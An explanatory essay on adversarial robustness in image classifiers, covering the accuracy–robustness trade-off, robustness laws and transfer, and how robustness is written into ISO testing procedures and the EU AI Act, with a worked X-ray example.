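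With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses its sign is right in 99.9% of cases. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves that mean from $0.03$ to $-0.03$, which makes the same classifier wrong in 99.9% of cases. The strong feature is always 1 or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

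Tsipras and colleagues proved that against an attacker who can shift each feature by at least $2\eta$, a classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=95\%$ this is $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate has at most 76%. The 19% limit comes from the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is misleading. A classifier with only 1% error must get at least four in five of these right, which requires following the weak features instead of the strong one. The attacker can make an ordinary case look exactly like one of these exceptions from the opposite class. The classifier then still follows the weak features at least four times in five, and gets those cases wrong. It is therefore right in at most a fifth of the ordinary cases, which is 19% of all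 cases. Including the other 5% doesn't raise the limit.

More data would not help, since the conflict lies in the distribution itself. The robust classifier is almost five points less accurate on undisturbed cases, and in this example it does better overall only if attackers alter more than about 5% of inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a related pattern on real images. With few training examples, worst-case training raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST's handwritten digits. As they added data, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. They argue that altered images act as extra training examples when data are scarce, but that with plenty of data the model does better by also using features that an attack can easily disrupt. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar trade-off among 18 ImageNet models. In a curve fitted to its results, the size of change needed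 to fool a model fell by about two-thirds as accuracy rose from 60% to 80%.

### Whether the cost is inevitable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes don't overlap as they do in Tsipras's example. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.21, nearly seven times the change of 0.031 that researchers usually allow an attacker. In the other three datasets it was at least three times the usual change, after they removed a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

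They then proved that separation makes a perfect robust classifier possible. Suppose images of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart, and the classifier chooses the class of the image closest to the input. If an image of a cat is changed by at most $r$, it is still within $r$ of a cat image and more than $r$ from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. But this classifier needs to know every possible image of every class, so the proof doesn't show that it can be learned.

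The measurements are also weaker evidence than they appear, because points in high-dimensional spaces tend to lie far apart. Wide gaps in a sample therefore don't show that the classes themselves are separate. A sample from Tsipras's distribution would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that distribution is both very accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, any two examples of opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, over 60 times the 0.06 that the attacker needs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution.

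Human vision is better evidence, because people recognise most objects accurately and small changes to the pixels don't mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues answer that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using features that people ignore. That could explain the last few points of accuracy, but it is a less convincing explanation of losses as large as the one on CIFAR-10 in the table. The table compares ordinary and worst-case training in Yang's experiments, with all accuracies in percent.

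| Dataset | Allowed change | Ordinary training | Same, attacked | Worst-case training | Same, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 99.2 | 59.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 95.9 | 2.7 | 91.7 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 43.5 |

Worst-case training did not lower accuracy on MNIST, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ten points. The attack took only ten steps to search for a harmful change, so a stronger one might have reduced accuracy under attack further.

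Much of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from poor generalisation. After worst-case training, the network classified about 93% of the training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of the test images. Even without an attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 16 points, compared with 6 after ordinary training. The more stable model therefore had the larger gap, but this doesn't contradict Xu and Mannor's theorem. Worst-case training stabilises the model only within 0.031 of each training image, and two different photographs nearly always differ by much more than that in some pixel. Cells that small would vastly outnumber the training images, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about the gap.

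Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of the model with worst-case training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to 85.2%, still well below the 93.9% of ordinary training with dropout. So better training methods can recover some of the lost accuracy.

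### How much data robustness needs

The remaining loss of accuracy may come from too little data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed problems in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an enormous number of examples. Each input has several large features, each either 1 or $-1$, and an arbitrary table assigns the right answer to each pattern of these features. One further, tiny feature also encodes the answer.

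An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million possible patterns. The training set contains at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess the labels of the rest, so its robust accuracy is barely above 50%. Each additional large feature doubles the number of patterns and the amount of data required.

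Real images partly share this structure. Prach and Lampert split the CIFAR-10 images into directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and removed the 512 directions with the most variation. Only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network trained on what was left still reached about 85% test accuracy. They then combined the remaining directions with the 16 that had the most variation. Ordinary training gave 86% accuracy on this dataset, whereas robust training gave a robust accuracy of only 35%. Much of what identifies an object in these pictures is apparently too faint for a robust model to use.

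In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training data raised the share of test images with a provably robust correct answer by about five percentage points. One network trained on the full dataset reached 61.7%. If the trend continued, reaching 90% would take about 50 times as much data, and probably more, since such curves flatten near the top. The networks were large enough to fit the existing training images robustly, so their size was not the limiting factor.

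Montasser (2023) proved in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* that any class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable, though sometimes only by a method that may choose a rule from outside the class. A developer who searches only one type of model may therefore miss a robust model that a broader search would find.

### How large a robust model has to be

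Size becomes a limit when there is more data to fit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples, each with $d$ input values, clearly more closely than the noise in the labels warrants. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

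$$L\ge\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

If a model has as many parameters as examples, $L$ is at least about $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for an MNIST digit of 784 pixels. Bringing $L$ down to about 1 takes roughly $nd$ parameters, 784 times as many.

The proof depends on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all inputs. Such a function is therefore unlikely to be $+1$ on half the examples and $-1$ on the other half. The chance that one fixed function matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

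Bubeck and Sellke also made what they call a highly speculative estimate for real data. Because images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced $d$ with a smaller effective dimension. For MNIST, the estimate was 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks trained robustly on it at the time had at most about a billion.

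A Lipschitz constant isn't suitable for a classifier, because dividing all its scores by 100 makes $L$ a hundred times smaller and leaves every answer as it was. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used stability $S$, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. They proved that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error that any model of its type can achieve, its stability is at most of the order of

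$$S\le\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

If a classifier has about as many parameters as there are examples, the average distance is therefore tiny in high dimensions, and a stable classifier again needs around $nd$ parameters. The proof covers finite collections of classifiers. Von Berg and colleagues proved a similar law for the infinite collections that real networks form, using a stricter measure, the average margin of the winning score divided by the Lipschitz constant.

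The same analysis gives a newer argument for robustness. For large models, the main term in its bound on the gap between training and true error is proportional to $\frac1S\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so doubling the stability $S$ halves that term. In the experiments, wider networks were both more stable and more accurate on test data. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that stability caused the accuracy, since width could have improved both. The fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 also reached only about 50% test accuracy, far below what good image models achieve.

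Under these laws, size is necessary for robustness but may not be enough. The laws apply only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training earlier could avoid this requirement. For an X-ray model with many wrong labels, that may take fewer resources than adding parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough, and nobody yet knows how closely real images satisfy isoperimetry.

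The laws also concern how a model fits its training data, and robustness there may not carry over to new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a simple inequality about this. If noise in the labels makes a squared loss below $\sigma^2$ impossible on new data, the training loss is $R$, and an attacker can move an input by $\rho$, then

$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\ge\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt R+L\rho\big)^2.$$

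For instance, with $\sigma^2=0.04$, $R=0.01$ and $L\rho=0.05$, the robust training loss is at most 0.0225 and the gap is at least 0.0175. A smooth model that has memorised noise looks more robust on its training examples than it will be on new ones.

### Robust models as a starting point

Models that lose accuracy through worst-case training can still be better starting points for other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ImageNet with and without worst-case changes, then adapted them to 12 other image tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers and food. When they froze the network and trained only a final layer, the robust networks did better on all 12 tasks, by an average of five points. Much of that average came from the two CIFAR datasets, where the gains were 14 and 21 points, and the average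 gain over the other ten tasks was under three. When they retrained the whole network, the average advantage fell to less than one point, and the ordinary networks were slightly ahead on two tasks.

The robust networks transferred better despite doing much worse on ImageNet. In one architecture, worst-case training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8%, but after retraining on CIFAR-10 the robust version scored 97.3% and the ordinary one 96.1%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better.

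One explanation, which Salman and colleagues treat as a hypothesis, is that a model that ignores tiny changes has to rely on larger patterns, closer to the ones people use, and these are useful for more tasks. The best amount of robustness varied widely between datasets. It was about ten times as high for the CIFAR datasets, whose images are small and coarse, as for most others, perhaps because some of the others involve telling similar birds or cars apart, which depends on details that a very robust model ignores. A developer would therefore have to try several levels of robustness for each new task.

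This kind of transfer needs labelled examples from the new task and retraining. If a hospital buys a new scanner and has 500 labelled images from it, Salman's results are a reason to start from a robust model. They don't show that the model would work on the new scanner's images before retraining.

### From attacks to natural shifts

Worst-case robustness can make a model less accurate under a natural shift, because it can favour features too large for a small attack to hide, whether or not they have anything to do with what the model is meant to detect. Suppose the strong feature in Tsipras's example is a metal marker on the X-ray, which agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases at the hospital that supplied the training data, and the weak features are faint signs in the lungs. An attacker limited to small pixel changes can hide the signs but not the marker, so worst-case training favours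 a model that relies on the marker. At a hospital where the marker has nothing to do with the diagnosis, that model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. A model that relied mainly on the lungs would stay above 99%.

Earlier research had found that worst-case training could increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when this happens. They studied a simplified case with one feature that always indicates the right class and another, the shortcut, that usually agrees with it in training. They trained a linear classifier, changed the training data in the direction most harmful to that classifier, trained a second classifier on the changed data, and tested the second one on data in which the shortcut no longer helped.

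Changes limited separately for each feature often reduced the second classifier's reliance on the shortcut when the shortcut was only moderately reliable in training. If the shortcut almost always agreed with the right answer, these changes helped only when the genuine feature was easier to learn. In many other cases the trade-off remained. The experiments used artificial data, though standard worst-case training gave similar results on it. This suggests that worst-case training of the X-ray model is riskiest when a conspicuous marker nearly always matches the diagnosis.

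The evidence from real data is also mixed. Worst-case training lowered accuracy on the video frames in Taori's study, but it helped in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models on recordings targeted at individual birds and tested them on continuous field recordings, which had different microphones, background noise and overlapping calls. Worst-case training improved the average score for identifying species in unattacked recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms, and it also made the models more resistant to attacks.

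The altered inputs may not account for all of that gain, because Heinrich's method also disturbs the model's parameters during training, which can improve generalisation by itself. The ordinary models used for comparison were trained with neither. The type of shift may also matter. A different microphone or a windy day changes a recording slightly almost everywhere, as the attacks in training do, whereas a video frame may show an object from a new angle.

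### Matching the disturbance to the shift

If worst-case training helps mainly when the changes used in training resemble those the model meets in use, developers can choose the training changes to match. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method that first learns how a natural condition such as snow or low contrast alters an image, then trains the classifier on the most harmful version of that condition. On photographs of street signs, classifiers trained this way did better than the baselines in conditions harsher than those they were trained on. The method still targets a stated range of disturbances, and developers must know in advance which conditions to train for.

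Shortcuts are the hardest shift to prepare for in this way. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared several kinds of shift, separately and together, and found that spurious correlations were considerably harder for models than the other shifts, and harder even than some combinations of them. A developer who doesn't know that a marker is a shortcut has no reason to vary it in training.

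The claim that robustness helps a model generalise is therefore true only for matching senses of "robustness" and "generalise". If a model's loss is similar across each of a few large cells, or its answers are stable over large distances, theory supports good performance on new data from the same source. Resistance to tiny worst-case changes does not ensure this, and on CIFAR-10 it came with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Such resistance often gives a better starting point for retraining. Under a natural shift it may help or harm, depending on which features survive the attack and whether they still indicate the right answer after the shift. A hospital that wants a model to cope with a new scanner should ask for results on images from other scanners, since a model that reads the marker could still score well against pixel attacks.

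## Writing robustness into requirements and tests

A hospital that asks a supplier for results on images from other scanners still has to decide what result would be good enough. ISO's quality model for AI systems doesn't set that threshold. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes that the model names the qualities a system should have but gives no metrics for measuring them. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated 8 December 2025, goes further by describing how to test a neural network's robustness statistically, from the first plans for a system to its retirement.

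### The procedure in the ISO draft

Before anyone trains a model, the organisation describes the domain in which it intends the system to work. It then lists the disturbances likely to occur there, giving the type, variability and intensity of each and a reason for including it. For the X-ray model, the domain might be adults imaged on three named scanners, and one disturbance might be graininess up to that of a half-dose scan.

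ISO describes two ways to build the list of risks. In planning, developers work from the top down, dividing the domain into conditions, as a carmaker might divide driving into weather, lighting and types of road. During development, they add to the list from the bottom up by collecting failures from real data and looking for causes they had not thought of. Each risk they add needs its own threshold.

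A disturbance is useful for testing when the tester still knows how the model should respond. A non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, suggests a test for a system that detects false reports (AESIA, 2025). The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words in each at random, and measures how much the system's output varies. In a 200-word report, that means changing ten words, and one of them could be the word that decides whether the report is believable. The system would then be right to change its answer, as were the language models that received mathematics problems with swapped digits. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the altered reports before counting failures.

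The next choice is how to measure robustness. Measuring the drop in performance requires correct labels for both normal and disturbed cases. A targeted test needs no labels, because it counts how often the output breaks a stated rule, such as "the answer must not change when someone adds a web address to the text". The draft also covers more mathematical methods, such as estimating the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. ISO recommends this method only for comparing models, because its result doesn't show whether a model is robust enough.

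Whoever runs the test must set the threshold beforehand and justify it by the task and the conditions in which the model will be used. Otherwise, a supplier who measures a drop of 5.4 points can then set the threshold at 6 so that the model passes.

Testers then apply each disturbance separately where possible, and afterwards in meaningful combinations. Combinations matter because a model may handle grainy images by using the outline of the lungs, and a portable scanner's blurred outlines by using texture, but fail when an image is both grainy and blurred. The number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all, since five disturbances allow 26 combinations of two or more and ten allow 1,013. If the hospital often uses low doses at the bedside, graininess and the portable scanner would be a sensible pair to test.

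The model has to meet a separate threshold in each part of the domain. The content of the test data must also be independent of the training data, as far as is practical.

Testing continues after release. Developers may move a network to cheaper hardware that rounds its numbers more coarsely, and ISO recommends checking that it still meets the thresholds there. While the system is in service, its operator regularly collects data representative of its current use and tests the system against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is high. A network that keeps learning needs testing on both the new data and the old, which would also show whether its performance on the old data has dropped.

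### How chance affects the verdict

Under the draft's rule for performance drops, a system counts as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold. That rule makes no allowance for sampling error. Suppose the X-ray model is right on 94% of 1,000 normal images and 90% of 1,000 disturbed images of other patients, and the threshold is a drop of 5 points. The measured drop is 4 points, so the model passes. Its standard error is

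$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94\times0.06}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.90\times0.10}{1{,}000}}\approx0.0121,$$

or 1.21 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value, from about 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the test is consistent with a true drop well above the threshold.

A model whose true accuracy fell from 94% to 88%, one percentage point more than allowed, would still pass about one test in five. If its supplier ran five such tests on fresh images and reported only the best, the model would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once. A contract should therefore fix the number of attempts as well as the threshold.

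The hospital could instead require the whole interval to lie below 5 points. The model above would then fail, although its true drop may well be acceptable. With the same measured accuracies, each set would need about 5,600 images to bring the top of the interval down to 5 points. A model with a true drop of 4 points would still pass only half the time with sets of that size, because half of all tests would measure a larger drop. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 11,500 images in each set. If the requirement covers ten disturbances and the model has an independent 80% chance of passing each one, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

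Pairing reduces the numbers. For some disturbances, testers can use two versions of the same image that differ only in the disturbance. Suppose the model is right on both versions of 890 images, only on the clean version of 50, only on the grainy version of 10, and on neither version of 50. The accuracies are again 94% and 90%, but the standard error is now

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06-0.04^2}{1{,}000}}\approx0.0076,$$

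because differences between patients no longer add to the uncertainty. The interval narrows to between 2.5 and 5.5 points, and about 2,250 pairs would bring its top down to 5. This works for graininess, which a program can add, but not for comparing standing patients with bedridden ones.

### A floor as well as a limit on the drop

A limit on how far accuracy may drop under a disturbance allows a weak model to pass if its accuracy hardly changes, and it can even reward making a model worse. A model whose accuracy falls from 94% to 88% fails a five-point limit. A developer could make it pass, with no benefit to patients, by lowering its accuracy on normal images to 92% and leaving its accuracy under the disturbance at 88%.

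A floor prevents this, but it isn't enough alone either, because a model could fall from 99% to a floor of 88% and make far more errors than the hospital had planned for. A usable requirement might read: "Accuracy must be at least 93% on normal images and at least 88% on half-dose images, and the drop between them must be at most five points." In the worked example, the 95% interval for accuracy on disturbed images runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%, so the model clears the 88% floor, although the evidence on its drop is inconclusive.

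The result also depends on what the supplier measures. Suppose 5% of patients are ill, and a disturbance reduces the share of ill patients the model detects from 90% to 60%, but the model still clears 95% of healthy ones. Accuracy falls only from 94.75% to 93.25%. The model would meet a requirement that accuracy fall by no more than five points, even though it now misses four times as many ill patients. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warn that a model can look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others, and mention "robustness hacking" as a subject for research. Fixing the metric together with the threshold removes most of the opportunity to choose a flattering metric. Where one kind of mistake is worse, the requirement should limit it separately. In AESIA's example, the worse mistake is treating a true report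 as false, because nobody would then deal with the report properly.

### Averages, worst groups and worst cases

Even with the metric fixed, results can be combined in several ways. The table shows three invented models tested on the same images under five disturbances. Four in five patients can stand and one in five is bedridden. The last column gives the share of images that each model classifies correctly under all five disturbances.

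| Model | Standing patients | Bedridden patients | Average | Worst group | Right under all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 80% | 92.8% | 80% | 72% |
| B | 92% | 90% | 91.6% | 90% | 78% |
| C | 91% | 86% | 90.0% | 86% | 85% |

Each model comes first on one of the three summary scores. Model A has the best average because most patients can stand. Model B treats the two groups most evenly. Model C makes the most mistakes, but it fails on mostly the same images whatever the disturbance, whereas A fails on different images under each disturbance.

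The average suits a hospital that expects the same mix of patients and disturbances as in the test. If every ward depends on the model, the worst group's score matters more. ISO's separate thresholds for parts of the domain are similar to using the worst group's score, since a good result in one part can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. The last score suits cases where an attacker can choose the disturbance, because the attacker needs only one that works.

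A worst-group score is reliable only if each group is large. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of twenty groups, and the test contains 50 images of each. The lowest of the twenty scores will typically be in the low eighties by chance. A supplier that tested few groups would therefore look better than one that divided its patients more finely, so the requirement should name the groups and give a minimum size for each.

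### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, including those used in medical devices, employment, education and law enforcement. The provision, published online by the European Commission as *Article 15*, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical thresholds, but providers must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

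The three duties are separate. Robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and the article gives backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve it. It also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes its own biased outputs as input. Cybersecurity covers outsiders' attempts to exploit weaknesses, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. Graininess in an X-ray therefore falls under robustness, while a change of the same size falls under cybersecurity if an attacker chose it.

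Nolte and colleagues found much of this wording hard to apply. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". They read the second phrase as spelling out the first, but note that the Act allows some remaining risk and that providers should balance its requirements and consider the state of the art. That balancing is essential because a provider could always make a system slightly more resilient by spending more money or giving up some accuracy. For cybersecurity, the Act requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have set a stricter standard for accidents because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers.

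"Consistently" has no definition either. Nolte and colleagues explain that, in machine learning research, low variance in a metric over time could count as consistency. But a model that performs equally poorly every quarter would then count as consistent, so this requirement needs a minimum level of performance too. It is also unclear whether "lifecycle" means only the time in service or includes design and development.

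Another difficulty is that the Act regulates systems, while researchers mostly test models. The X-ray system might include a check that sends images of hands to a radiologist, so the system could be robust to such images even though the model is not. ISO also allows for such checks, and the tester then measures how well the check detects the inputs it should hand over. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then combine the results, but they acknowledge that components can depend on one another. If the check and the model both fail on the same blurred images, separate scores will make the system look safer than it is. Testing the whole system on those images would reveal the problem.

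The rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning, but a fixed model can also change the outcomes it predicts, such as when a high risk score leads to extra care. Nolte and colleagues think the general duty of consistent performance may still cover such loops. They also point out that the Act explicitly requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as large language models, to ensure cybersecurity but not robustness. Someone who builds a high-risk system on such a model must still meet Article 15, but may not know how the model's developer tested it against shifts or noise.

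### Postponed dates and missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law moved back a year to 2 August 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). These products include medical devices, so the later date would apply to most hospitals' X-ray models.

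Morgan Lewis attributes the delay mainly to slow progress on technical standards and guidance. Standards matter here because Article 15 sets no thresholds or methods. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items in the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.

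CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A year later, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

The standard meant to cover robustness has also changed scope. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, described prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness. That December, AESIA still expected it to become the basis for assessing both. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN now gives a matching abstract under the old title and lists a draft for January 2027.

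Accuracy and robustness appear to have moved to new parts of the same series. DIN lists Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness as projects begun on 4 August 2026. That left less than sixteen months before the first systems must comply, though work done under the old plan may carry over. The cybersecurity standard is further along. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

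Critics object to the Act's demands and to how its standards are developed, as well as to the timetable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment provided more time but left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) raises the concern that few outsiders can see how the standards are developed. Openness matters particularly for robustness because whoever chooses the thresholds decides how many errors the public must accept. Until a standard exists, a provider can follow the ISO draft and document its choices, but this does not give it the presumption of compliance.

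### Disturbances that nobody listed

A robustness test covers only the disturbances on its list, and an unlisted one may cause an accident. This seriously limits what a pass can mean, but the test is still better than relying on test accuracy, which covers even fewer conditions. For example, if nobody anticipated a new kind of hip implant that causes bright streaks across an image, both tests will miss the problem, but the robustness test will have covered graininess and tilt.

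The bottom-up method shortens the list of unknowns over time. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate how many remain, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a hospital has logged 300 failures and sorted them by cause, and 18 of them each have a cause that appears only once. Then about 18 in 300 future failures, or 6%, will have a cause not yet seen. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same and that somebody notices the failures, but a missed diagnosis may not be discovered for years.

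Learning from failures also means that some patients suffer them first. For high-risk uses, the list therefore needs a fallback that works without identifying the cause of a failure, such as a second reading whenever the model is unsure. Since a model can be confident on strange images, a radiologist should also check a random sample of its confident answers.

### Training for the test

Once a test is public, developers can train on it. If they add grain to their training images and the model then copes with grainy X-rays, the test has done what the hospital wanted. But training on the test is a problem when the model learns the particular test images, or patterns specific to the program that adds the noise. A model that scores 92% on images with programmed grain but 84% on real half-dose scans has learned some of those patterns.

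A tester can therefore publish the list of disturbances, the metric and the thresholds, but keep the images private and replace them regularly. ISO's requirement that test content be independent of training data supports this, though the qualification "as far as is reasonably practical" could be used to excuse some overlap. It also helps to include some private disturbances inside the stated domain, such as a kind of blur the developer hasn't seen, because training on one kind of blur doesn't necessarily protect against others. But when the images are private, a supplier that fails can't check whether the test was fair. An independent laboratory could release the old images each time it replaces them, which would let suppliers check past results without letting them prepare for the next test.

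### The cost of testing

*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* lists testing costs among the obstacles to measuring AI quality. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds between €23,850 and €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Robustness testing is only part of compliance. But at a hypothetical, modest price of €5 per radiologist's label, labelling two separate sets of 5,600 images for a single disturbance would cost €56,000, more than the top of that range.

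Much of the cost is avoidable. Adding grain doesn't change the diagnosis, so the 2,250 pairs that give the same precision need only one label each and would cost €11,250. The same labelled images can be reused to test tilt, blur and any other disturbance that a program can add. Targeted tests need no labels. Money for new labels can go to disturbances that no program can imitate well, such as a different group of patients. Tests can be repeated more often where the risk is higher, as ISO proposes.

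The remaining cost is fixed, so small users pay the most per image. A €20,000 test adds 20 cents per image when spread over 100,000 images a year. A hospital that built its own model for 2,000 images a year would pay €10 per image, and might do better to share a test set with other hospitals or have radiologists read the images without a model.
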